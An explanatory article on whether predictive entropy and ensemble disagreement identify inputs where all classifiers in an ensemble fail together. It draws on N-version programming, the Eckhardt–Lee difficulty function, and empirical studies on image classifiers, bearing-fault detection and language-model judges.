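# Whether predictive uncertainty identifies inputs where ensemble classifiers fail together

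## What it means for classifiers to fail together

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, such as labelling a photograph "cat", "dog" or "fox". A language model does a similar job when it answers a question with a fixed or checkable answer, because its answer is either right or wrong. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that do the same task on the same input. Engineers build ensembles to protect against errors. They average the members' class probabilities or take a majority vote, and expect that when one member is wrong, the others will usually outweigh it.

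Combining classifiers works only if the members err on different inputs. When all of them misclassify the same photograph, choosing among their answers cannot give the right one. The operator doesn't know which photographs these are, because inputs arrive without labels, but can see the members' probabilities. The usual summary of their spread is predictive entropy, which is high when the ensemble's averaged probabilities are spread over several classes. If high entropy marked the inputs where members fail together, the operator could act in advance by abstaining or routing. Abstaining means declining to answer some inputs, and coverage is the share still answered. Routing means sending an input to another model, usually because the current one is uncertain. A cascade does this in sequence.

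Researchers disagree about whether entropy can identify inputs where an ensemble's classifiers fail together. Some argue that joint failures occur mostly on hard inputs, which produce high entropy. Others argue that the failures that matter are confident errors that the members share, which leave entropy low. The disagreement is hard to follow or settle without exact definitions of "fail together" and "uncertain".

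### Joint failure and identical failure

Suppose an ensemble of two classifiers is shown a photograph of a fox, and one answers "cat" while the other answers "dog". This is a joint failure because every member is wrong on the same input. Anyone who compares the two answers can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing what the animal is.

Now suppose both members answer "cat". This joint failure is also an identical failure, meaning that the members give the same wrong answer. Comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error, because the members would also agree if both were right.

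The number of classes affects whether members that fail together give the same wrong answer. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so members that fail together always give the same answer. If two members disagree, one of them must be right, so they have not failed together. With a thousand image classes, or an arithmetic problem whose answer could be any number, there are many wrong answers, so members can fail together and still disagree.

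Joint failure is stricter than ensemble error because it requires every member to be wrong. If three members classify a fox as "cat", "cat" and "fox", the majority vote is wrong, but this is not a joint failure because one member is right.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, distinguished differing from identical wrong outputs in backup programs for critical systems such as flight control, but grouped both as "coincident errors". They reasoned that detecting a disagreement in mid-flight is little help if nothing can take over from the failed programs. Abstention and routing rely on a person or another model being able to take over. When one can, differing wrong outputs are much less harmful than identical ones, because the disagreement makes the failure visible.

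### Measuring how often members fail together

The joint failure rate, written β, is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give a formula for the share of inputs on which at least one member is right, which is the complement of β. They call it "coverage of errors", which is different from coverage in the sense of the share of inputs answered. No rule that picks one of the members' answers can have an error rate below β, but averaging their probabilities occasionally can. For example, if the correct answer is fox, and one member gives 50% to cat, 45% to fox and 5% to dog while another gives 5% to cat, 45% to fox and 50% to dog, both members are wrong but the average ranks fox first.

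A joint failure rate means little without the members' own error rates. Two members that are each wrong on 30% of inputs will both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors are independent. The error correlation, ρ, accounts for this chance overlap. It is the Pearson correlation between two members' scores, where a member scores 1 on each input it gets wrong and 0 on each input it gets right.

For two members with the same failure rate p, a short derivation connects ρ to joint failure. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The product of the two scores equals 1 only when both members are wrong, so the mean of the product is P(both fail), and the covariance is P(both fail) − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

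ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

and therefore

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each member has an error rate of p = 0.01 and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), they fail together on 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000. With ρ = 0.5, they fail together on 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505 of inputs, or about one in 200. Adding the second member then cuts the rate of unrecoverable error by about half instead of a hundredfold. When p is small, ρp(1 − p) is much larger than p² even at modest correlations, so a low error rate in each member is a poor guide to how often both fail.

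The conditional failure rate is the probability that a second member is wrong given that the first is wrong. Dividing the formula above by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), which is 0.01 in the uncorrelated case and 0.505 in the correlated one. Reliability engineers use a closely related quantity called the β-factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) repeats a calculation for a system that works only if at least two of its three components work, with a target failure probability below one in a thousand. Each component could fail with probability 0.018 if failures were independent, but with β-factors of the size engineers had observed, that probability had to be below 0.005.

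When two ensemble members have different error rates, the Pearson correlation between their errors cannot reach 1, even if one member misclassifies every input that the other does. Some researchers therefore report the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each member's right/wrong scores come from applying a threshold to an unobserved, normally distributed variable, and estimates the correlation between the two variables. Unequal error rates do not cap it in the same way, but its value depends on an assumption about variables that nobody observes.

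### Where the problem comes from

Software engineers faced the problem of joint failure before builders of classifiers did. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method is appealing because, if each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together only once in a million. Companies disagreed about whether to use it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations through which engineers find mistakes in the requirements.

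Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

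Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs with shared failures, a tenth of the observed count. The test statistic was 100 standard deviations from the value expected under independence. The paper cautions that the experiment covered only one small application. It concludes that calculations assuming independence would overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method is useless.

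Four programmers wrongly assumed that, at limited numerical precision, comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves. This shared mistake caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. Another shared fault, forgetting that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed. Counting those failures alone, the first program's failure rate is 1 when the second fails, the second's is 0.16 when the first fails, and the Pearson correlation is 0.40. Ensemble members can therefore share a misconception but seldom fail together, and the correlation between two members can be well below 1 even when every failure of one coincides with a failure of the other.

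*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

### The difficulty function

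Eckhardt and Lee proposed a model of why independently written programs fail together, and it carries over directly to classifiers. The model starts from the population of all programs that a development process could produce. For a neural network, this is the population of all networks that a training procedure could produce from different random starts. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a member drawn at random from this population fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors; the later literature calls it the difficulty function.

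Draw two members independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the rate over all inputs, average this square:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two members failed independently, both would fail with probability (E[θ])², since E[θ] is the failure rate of an average member. The variance of θ is the excess over this probability. It is zero only if θ is the same on every input, so even members chosen independently will, on average, fail together more often than chance whenever some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks the condition at random. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability ½(0.16) + ½(0.36) = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25.

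Combining this equation with the earlier formula gives ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], where p = E[θ]. The case worked above, p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, arises, for instance, if members fail about half the time on 2% of inputs and never fail on the rest.

For N members, the probability that all fail is E[θᴺ]. This falls as N grows, but never below the share of inputs on which θ(x) = 1, where every member the process could produce fails. Majority voting is more fragile, because adding members makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where θ(x) exceeds one half. Even when θ is low everywhere, its variation across inputs increases the number of members needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no more than 10% of programs fail on any input, yet a voting system needs seventeen versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion. If failures were independent, five would be enough.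 Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ and chose that distribution by hand, so the example shows how large an error the independence assumption can introduce but is not evidence of how real programs behave.

The model describes averages over the pairs that a process might produce, so a particular pair of classifiers can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee compare the mistake of judging one pair this way to calling a coin biased after two heads. The model also assumes independent draws. If one language model learned from another's outputs, the two are not independent, and they may fail together more than the variance of θ accounts for.

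Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when the members come from different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. Littlewood's later paper sets out the equation, for hardware components, and notes that the mathematics for software is similar:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

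Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each member built by method A has a 2% chance of failing on any photograph taken at night and never fails on daytime photographs, members built by method B do the reverse, and half the photographs are of each kind. Both methods have an average failure rate of 1%. A member from A and a member from B never fail together, whereas they would fail together on one input in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Two members from method A would fail together on one input in 5,000.

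This is the theoretical case for mixing architectures or training data in an ensemble, but it is easy to overstate. Littlewood and Miller claimed only that behaviour better than independence is "theoretically possible". *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) applies the model to image classifiers and incorrectly states that methods with different difficulty functions will produce negatively correlated failures. If method B fails exactly half as often as method A on every input, the two functions differ but their covariance is still positive. Using different methods helps to the extent that they tend to fail on different inputs, which has to be measured.

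An input with high difficulty, θ(x), need not produce visible uncertainty, because θ(x) counts failures regardless of their cause. A blurred photograph may have a high θ(x) because it has too little detail for any member to classify reliably. A sharp photograph may have an equally high θ(x) because every training set had the same misleading pattern, such as foxes that appear only against snow.

### Predictive entropy and its two parts

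Nobody can compute θ(x) for a fresh input, since that would take the right answer. Entropy needs only the members' outputs. An image classifier typically gives a probability for each class. Averaging these over the members gives the ensemble's probability p̄(y) for each class y, and the predictive entropy is

H = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y),

measured in bits. It is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K classes, when the probability is even across all of them.

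Probabilities can be spread out in the average for two reasons. Each member may be unsure by itself, or the members may be sure of different things. To separate the two, compute the entropy of each member's own probabilities and average those entropies. What remains of the predictive entropy after subtracting this average is the disagreement term, which information theorists call the mutual information:

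predictive entropy = average member entropy + disagreement term.

Three cases, each with two ensemble members, show how the parts vary. Probabilities are listed in the order cat, dog, fox, and entropies are in bits.

| Case | First member | Second member | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
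| Both confident but opposed | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.99, 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Both confident and agreed | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In the opposed case, the two sets of probabilities average to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the members. With two members, this disagreement term cannot exceed 1 bit.

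If the photograph shows a fox, all three rows of the table are joint failures. If it shows a cat instead, the members that agree are both right, but their entropies do not change. Entropy depends only on the outputs, so any connection between it and error has to come from how the members were trained and which inputs they receive.

When every member is wrong with low entropy, the ensemble makes a confident shared error. The disagreement term still raises the predictive entropy if the wrong answers differ, as they do when the opposed members are shown a fox, but neither term raises it if the answers are identical. Members can also fail identically when entropy is high, for example when two unsure members both lean slightly towards "cat". How often each case occurs, including whether ρ is higher among high-entropy inputs, is an empirical question.

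Machine-learning papers often treat average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the data that no amount of training removes, and the disagreement term as epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but object to these names. Predictive entropy depends only on the average prediction, so it is the same for the unsure pair and the opposed pair, even though the two situations differ. The disagreement term also isn't largest where ignorance is greatest. For a yes/no question, it is about 0.28 bits for a learner that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the standard representation of complete ignorance, but a full bit for one split evenly between a certain yes and a certain no. Wimmer and colleagues add that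 ensembles of neural networks usually have only five to ten members because training takes a lot of computation, so the estimates are coarse, especially for the disagreement term. Both quantities can still be useful warning signals, but a low disagreement term is weak evidence that the members are right.

The disagreement term is easily confused with the "disagreement measure", which Rosales and colleagues list among the established ways of comparing two classifiers. That measure is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right. It requires labelled data and describes a whole test set, whereas the disagreement term needs no labels and has a value for each input.

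Language models need a different procedure, because a model that writes out an answer does not supply a probability for each possible answer. Experimenters usually put the same question to the model several times with some randomness in the choice of words, group the replies that give the same final answer, and treat the share of replies in each group as that answer's probability. Ten replies to an arithmetic problem might contain "12" seven times, "15" twice and "20" once, which gives an entropy of 1.16 bits. Ten replies of "12" give an entropy of zero, whether or not 12 is correct. Grouping free-text replies takes judgement, since "Paris" and "the French capital" should count as one answer.

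Repeatedly querying a single model measures only the variation in that model's own answers. For an ensemble of different models, the experimenter pools the answer shares across models and splits the resulting entropy as before. If one model always answers "12" and another always answers "15", each has an entropy of zero and the pair has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from disagreement. The estimate also depends on the number of replies sampled. If a model gives a second answer one time in twenty, that answer will be missing from 60% of ten-reply samples, so a measured entropy of zero doesn't rule out variation. Small counts also introduce errors into β and ρ.

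## The case that uncertainty finds joint failures

The case for entropy starts from the difficulty function. Some photographs are blurred, some could fairly carry either of two labels, and some show a thing that hardly appears in the training data. Every member struggles with such an input, because the trouble lies in the input itself. A member that struggles usually spreads its probability over several classes. Sorting inputs by entropy should therefore sort them, at least roughly, by the chance that all members fail. In steps:

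1. Inputs differ in difficulty, so θ(x) is higher on some than on others.
2. On any given input, members fail independently of one another, so N members all fail with probability θ(x)ᴺ, which rises with θ(x).
3. Entropy rises with θ(x).
4. Therefore entropy ranks inputs by their chance of joint failure.

Few people dispute that inputs differ in difficulty. Networks that differ only in their random initialization plausibly err independently on a given input, and researchers have extended this assumption to language models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model a hidden score that combines a factor common to all models with noise specific to that model. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. For a fixed value of the common factor, the models err independently and with the same probability.

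The argument depends most on the claim that entropy rises with θ(x). Suppose a large pool of members answers a yes/no question, each with full confidence, and a share θ of them is wrong. The averaged probabilities are then θ and 1 − θ, so entropy peaks at θ = 0.5 and is the same (0.47 bits) at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. With K classes and wrong answers spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the peak moves up to θ = 1 − 1/K, or 0.9 for ten classes. If all the wrong answers fall on one class, the peak is at 0.5 again. Entropy therefore rises with θ over nearly the whole range only when there are many wrong classes and the members' wrong answers are spread among them.

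The argument can hold despite some exceptions, because a ranking only has to be right on average. Suppose the pool splits evenly on some yes/no questions and nine to one on others, and two further members then answer. On the evenly split questions, both fail 25% of the time. On the nine-to-one questions, both fail 1% of the time if the majority is right and 81% if it is wrong. Entropy still ranks the two groups correctly if the majority is wrong on fewer than 30% of the nine-to-one questions. With five further members, the limit drops to about 5%. In a perfectly calibrated pool, answers given 90% probability are right 90% of the time, so the majority would be wrong on 10% of the nine-to-one questions. Entropy would then rank the groups correctly for joint failures of two members but not of five.

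### Evidence that entropy ranks errors

Most current work builds on two papers from 2017. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles, which train several copies of a network from different random starts and average their probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification, in which a classifier answers only when it is confident enough, to deep networks. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) caution in *JUCAL* that training settings chosen for other reasons determine how much the members differ. As a result, an ensemble can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones at the same time, which matters when ranking inputs by uncertainty.

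There is good evidence that difficulty depends more on the input than on the classifier. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) showed that the number of layers a single network needs to reach its final prediction for an image can be used to estimate the entropy of an ensemble's votes on that image. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions using five uncertainty methods, one of them a deep ensemble of five networks. When classifying lesions as malignant or not, the methods ranked the 5,920 test images by entropy in similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91.

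Koole and colleagues also came close to testing whether entropy rises with θ(x). For each image, they counted how many of four methods were wrong and compared that count with the fifth method's entropy. Mean entropy rose with the count, then dipped on the images that all four got wrong. The count only roughly approximates θ(x), and the methods agree partly because they share training data and a network design. A cleaner check used 3,289 lesions that the original sources had labelled indeterminate and that were kept out of training. Every method gave these lesions higher mean entropy than the test images. This supports the link between ambiguity and entropy, but it isn't evidence about the images where entropy dipped.

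Researchers usually score an error ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and the maximum is 1. On the skin lesions, the deep ensemble scored 0.889 and a single network scored 0.881. The ensemble also had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), at 0.012 against 0.016. AURC is the error rate on the answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. Some of the AURC gap comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy (92.6% against 91.1%), since AURC falls when there are fewer errors.

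Other comparisons also find that uncertainty ranks inputs usefully and that extra ensemble members improve the ranking only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports a misclassification-detection score of 99.32 out of 100 for a five-member deep ensemble and 99.18 for a purpose-built single model. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found that deep ensembles were better at selective classification than kinds of ensemble that need less computation, on a task that labels every pixel of an image. In the largest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran eighteen of them on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. Most came within 0.014 of a plain network's AUROC.

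A supporter of the argument can take this small gain as support, because if the difficulty lies in the input, one competent member should be able to detect it. The same benchmark roughly indicates how much ambiguity contributes to uncertainty. On images labelled by several people, the uncertainties from nearly all the methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the people's disagreement. Since ties in the human labels keep the highest achievable correlation below 1, this is a moderate relationship, and other causes of uncertainty must account for much of the rest.

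For language models, most of the numbers come from single models. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.88 for predictive entropy, depending on the model and the set of questions. Grouping replies by meaning before computing the entropy gives 0.70 to 0.84. These AUROCs are well above chance, but at the lower end, when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer looks more certain in about three pairs out of ten.

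An ensemble can do more here, because different language models often consistently give different answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes two models that each consistently give a different wrong answer to a factual question. Adding disagreement between models to each model's own variability improved the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions about music, also argues that an ensemble gives an operator more information than a single model because its entropy splits into two parts. Measuring disagreement is the strongest reason to use several members, and it covers joint failures in which the members give different wrong answers.

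### The bearing-fault study

Entropy might rank errors only because it repeats what the leading class probabilities already show. Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, using vibration recordings to tell a normal bearing from one with a fault in a ball, the inner ring or the outer ring. Their ensemble averages the probabilities of three dissimilar models: a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and logistic regression. They tested it on an operating condition left out of training.

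All the evidence about entropy comes from one of the two datasets, recorded at Jiangnan University, because the ensemble made no errors on the main test with the other. The ensemble's members were trained on recordings of bearings turning at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute, then tested on 5,859 short recordings at 1,000. The ensemble classified 40.6% of these correctly, while always answering "normal" would have scored 50.0%.

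The error rate was 74.6% for recordings above the median entropy and 44.2% for those below it. To test whether a strong runner-up class explained this gap, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues sorted the recordings into five bands by the runner-up's probability. Higher entropy went with more error in all five bands, and the relationship was statistically significant in four. The correlation was 0.64 when the runner-up's probability was 0.1 to 0.2, but it was indistinguishable from zero (0.05) when that probability was 0.4 to 0.6. Controlling for the top two probabilities together left a correlation of 0.22, so entropy carries some information about error that those two probabilities don't.

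An operator could use entropy here to pick out the recordings least likely to be misclassified, but not the ones most likely to be. In the tenth of recordings with the lowest entropy, 15.5% of predictions were wrong. The error rate peaked at 84.5% in the fifth tenth and stayed between 71% and 78% in the half with the highest entropy.

Disagreement did worse. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues measured it as the share of members whose predicted class differed from the ensemble's, which is cruder than the disagreement term. After they controlled for entropy and the top two probabilities, disagreement added nothing significant (partial correlation 0.017, p = 0.20). They suggest that entropy already contains most of what disagreement could add. Even a rule combining the two, tuned on the test data, lowered the AURC only from 0.39154 to 0.39150.

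In the low-entropy half of the dataset, the ensemble was wrong on 28.2% of the 1,612 recordings where all members agreed and on 63.7% of the 1,318 where at least one disagreed. A linear correlation over the whole dataset can miss this kind of effect.

The significance tests make all these results look firmer than they are, because neighbouring recordings overlap by half and the test data come from only four files, one per class. The researchers present the results as descriptions of this test set. They scored errors in the combined prediction and did not measure joint failure directly.

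### Choosing a measure and an ensemble

The two parts of entropy, average member entropy and the disagreement term, usually pick out the same inputs, so an operator rarely has to decide which to trust. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between them for twelve methods, including deep ensembles. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also scarce in ImageNet. Using a different way of splitting uncertainty, they estimated this unavoidable part at 0.45 at most, so most of the overlap comes from the measures rather than from the images.

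The choice between average member entropy and the disagreement term therefore matters little for ranking inputs, and their sum, predictive entropy, is a sensible default. When average member entropy is low, a low disagreement term adds little reassurance, because the two are nearly always low together. This may not hold for ensembles of dissimilar members. Within each method, the benchmark's members are variants of one network. The three members in the bearing-fault study often disagreed at low entropy, and their disagreement was informative. Even if the two parts correlate highly across a test set, they can diverge on a few inputs, and joint failures may also be few.

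How the members come to differ may matter too. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building a five-member ensemble for outlining organs and other structures in medical images. In a deep ensemble, every member trains on all the data but from a different random start. In a cross-validation ensemble, each member trains on a different 80% of the data, so members may disagree about a rare structure simply because some saw fewer examples of it. Seven of the fourteen studies it surveyed mislabelled a cross-validation ensemble as a deep ensemble.

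The paper ranked cases by how poorly the members' outlines overlapped, and measured how well this ranking found bad outlines. The deep ensemble had a lower (better) AURC than the cross-validation ensemble on all three datasets, at 9.3 against 9.7, 4.4 against 4.6, and 5.5 against 5.7 (multiplied by 100). The differences are small, and the paper marks none of them as statistically significant. This is weak support for preferring deep ensembles in classification, because the task is outlining and the score is disagreement rather than entropy. On two of the datasets, the cross-validation ensemble's entropy matched disagreement among human experts slightly better, even though that ensemble was worse at finding failures. This fits poorly with an argument that treats ambiguity as a main cause of failure.

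### From ensemble errors to joint failures

Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors of a single model or of the combined prediction. Joint failures, in which every model is wrong, can be much rarer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. A majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so about nine in ten of the vote's errors were not joint failures. An uncertainty score could rank the vote's errors well by finding questions on which the models disagree, and still miss the questions that every model gets wrong.

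The bearing-fault study has the same gap. A joint failure there requires logistic regression to be wrong. Logistic regression was wrong on 42.1% of recordings and the ensemble on 59.4%, so at least 29% of the ensemble's errors were not joint failures. The published counts also imply about 475 identical failures, of which about 455 fell in the low-entropy half. Some imbalance was expected because agreement lowers entropy, but it is still evidence against the argument that uncertainty finds joint failures. The counts are not enough to determine how many joint failures had differing wrong answers.

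Supporters can reply that ensemble errors and joint failures overlap heavily in the ensembles people usually build. When every member is wrong, the combined prediction is almost always wrong too, so a score that identifies most ensemble errors should also identify many joint failures. Fifteen different language models are also an unfavourable case, because having more members, and more varied ones, makes it more likely that at least one is right. If three members each fail independently with probability θ on a given input, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ and all three are wrong with probability θ³. Joint failures therefore make up three quarters of the vote's errors at θ = 0.9 and one quarter at θ = 0.5.

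The reply is therefore strongest where θ(x) is close to 1. But if members give the same wrong answer on such inputs, they mostly agree, and entropy can be high only if each member is individually unsure. The dip that Koole and colleagues found suggests that members are less unsure on these inputs than on slightly easier ones.

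## The case that uncertainty misses the errors members share

Engineers usually train an ensemble's members on the same or overlapping data, by similar methods, and often with the same network design. If all of that data shows foxes only against snow, as in the earlier example, each member may assign "fox" a probability of 99% for a sharp photograph of a dog in snow. Both parts of entropy are then near zero, as they would be for a real fox.

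On this view, the argument from difficulty fails because entropy does not always rise with θ(x). A misleading pattern makes members both more likely to be wrong and more confident, so it raises θ(x) while lowering entropy. When members then fail together, the low entropy gives the operator no reason to abstain or route the input elsewhere.

### Why shared errors cancel out of disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this argument into mathematical form. Their ensemble members are judges, which are models that score the responses of another language model. A judge errs by scoring a response too high or too low. Leaving aside any constant offset that a judge has on a given prompt, judge j's score for a response is

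r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all the judges share, and u_j is the judge's own error. The average of J judges' scores is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of their own errors. Subtracting this from one judge's score gives

r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū.

The shared error c has cancelled, along with the true quality. Any measure of disagreement built from these differences therefore depends only on the judges' own errors. If c and the u_j are independent with mean zero, and the u_j all have the same variance, then

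variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] Var(u),

where disagreement is the mean squared difference from the average score. Adding judges shrinks Var(u)/J but leaves Var(c) untouched.

Suppose four judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average score has an error variance of 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. If the correlation is 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.925 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.075. The two figures add up to 1 in both cases, so for judges of a given quality, less disagreement means that more error remains after averaging.

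But an operator doesn't know how accurate the judges are, and low disagreement could also mean that they are all accurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case. For any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, adding h to each response's true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. The same scores could therefore come from judges that are right or from judges that all overrate the same responses. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble (an external anchor) or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

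Random error in the anchor is also indistinguishable from error that the judges share. If the anchor's error has variance τ², comparing the judges with it adds τ² to the apparent covariance between every pair of judges. A second anchor can remove this term if the two anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The operator estimates the judges' errors against each anchor separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates.

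Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge from outside the ensemble. They found that the scores of two outside judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They confirmed the two-anchor correction only on simulated data.

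### From scores to class labels

The proof that outputs alone cannot reveal a shared error applies directly to classifiers. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the ensemble, either a correct label or a substitute such as a person's judgement, a test that runs the program a model has written, or another model's answer. Labelled test data can also show how often low-entropy answers are wrong. Applying that rate to new inputs assumes that they resemble the test data, and the rate doesn't show which confident answers are wrong.

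The cancellation applies only partly to classifiers. It requires scores on a common numerical scale, so that errors can be added and subtracted, and class labels such as "cat" and "dog" cannot be subtracted. The disagreement term is still zero whenever the members give identical probabilities, even if they are all wrong. But a judge in this model gives a single number, while a classifier gives a probability for each class, which can reflect its own uncertainty. Members that share an error on a blurred photograph may each spread their probability over several classes. The argument therefore shows that the disagreement term can miss shared errors, but not how often average member entropy misses them too.

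The assumption that shared and individual errors are independent is also doubtful for classifiers. When a misleading pattern makes every member nearly certain of the wrong class, their probabilities for that class are all close to 1 and can differ only slightly. Disagreement would then be lowest where the shared error is largest.

A covariance also does not determine the joint failure rate, β. Suppose three members are each wrong on half of all inputs, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence would imply. If exactly two members are wrong on three quarters of inputs and none on the rest, the three never all fail together, so β is 0. If all three are wrong on a quarter of inputs and exactly one is wrong on each of the others, β is 0.25. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

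Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. All 67 language models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081). The common-factor model described earlier, fitted to the measured tetrachoric correlations, predicted only 0.021, and a version that allowed every pair its own correlation predicted 0.023. A small group of problems that every model fails, however capable, would explain the excess. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the count doesn't show whether the models were confident in their answers.

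### Uncertainty collapse

The disagreement term can also shrink because of how an ensemble is built. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) proves that this happens when each member is itself an ensemble, and calls it "epistemic uncertainty collapse".

Suppose an ensemble has four classifiers as its members, two certain of "cat" and two certain of "dog". Its disagreement term is 1 bit and its average member entropy is zero. If we instead pair each "cat" classifier with a "dog" classifier and treat each pair's averaged probabilities as one member, both members give 50% to each class. The disagreement term is then zero and the average member entropy is 1 bit.

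In general, as the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over every network that the training process could produce, so the disagreement between groups vanishes. The networks within each group still disagree, but someone who sees only the group averages cannot measure this as disagreement. In an experiment with 24 image classifiers, Kirsch found that larger groups made the disagreement term slightly worse at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

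Predictive entropy stays at 1 bit throughout the four-classifier example because regrouping the same classifiers doesn't change their overall average prediction. This kind of collapse therefore harms operators who rely on the disagreement term alone, but not those who use predictive entropy.

Larger networks show a similar pattern. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to read handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider. The mean disagreement term on test digits fell from 0.040 to 0.010, while accuracy rose only from 97.97% to 98.50%, so the networks' outputs became alike much faster than they became accurate. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training, the term fell from 0.228 to 0.110.

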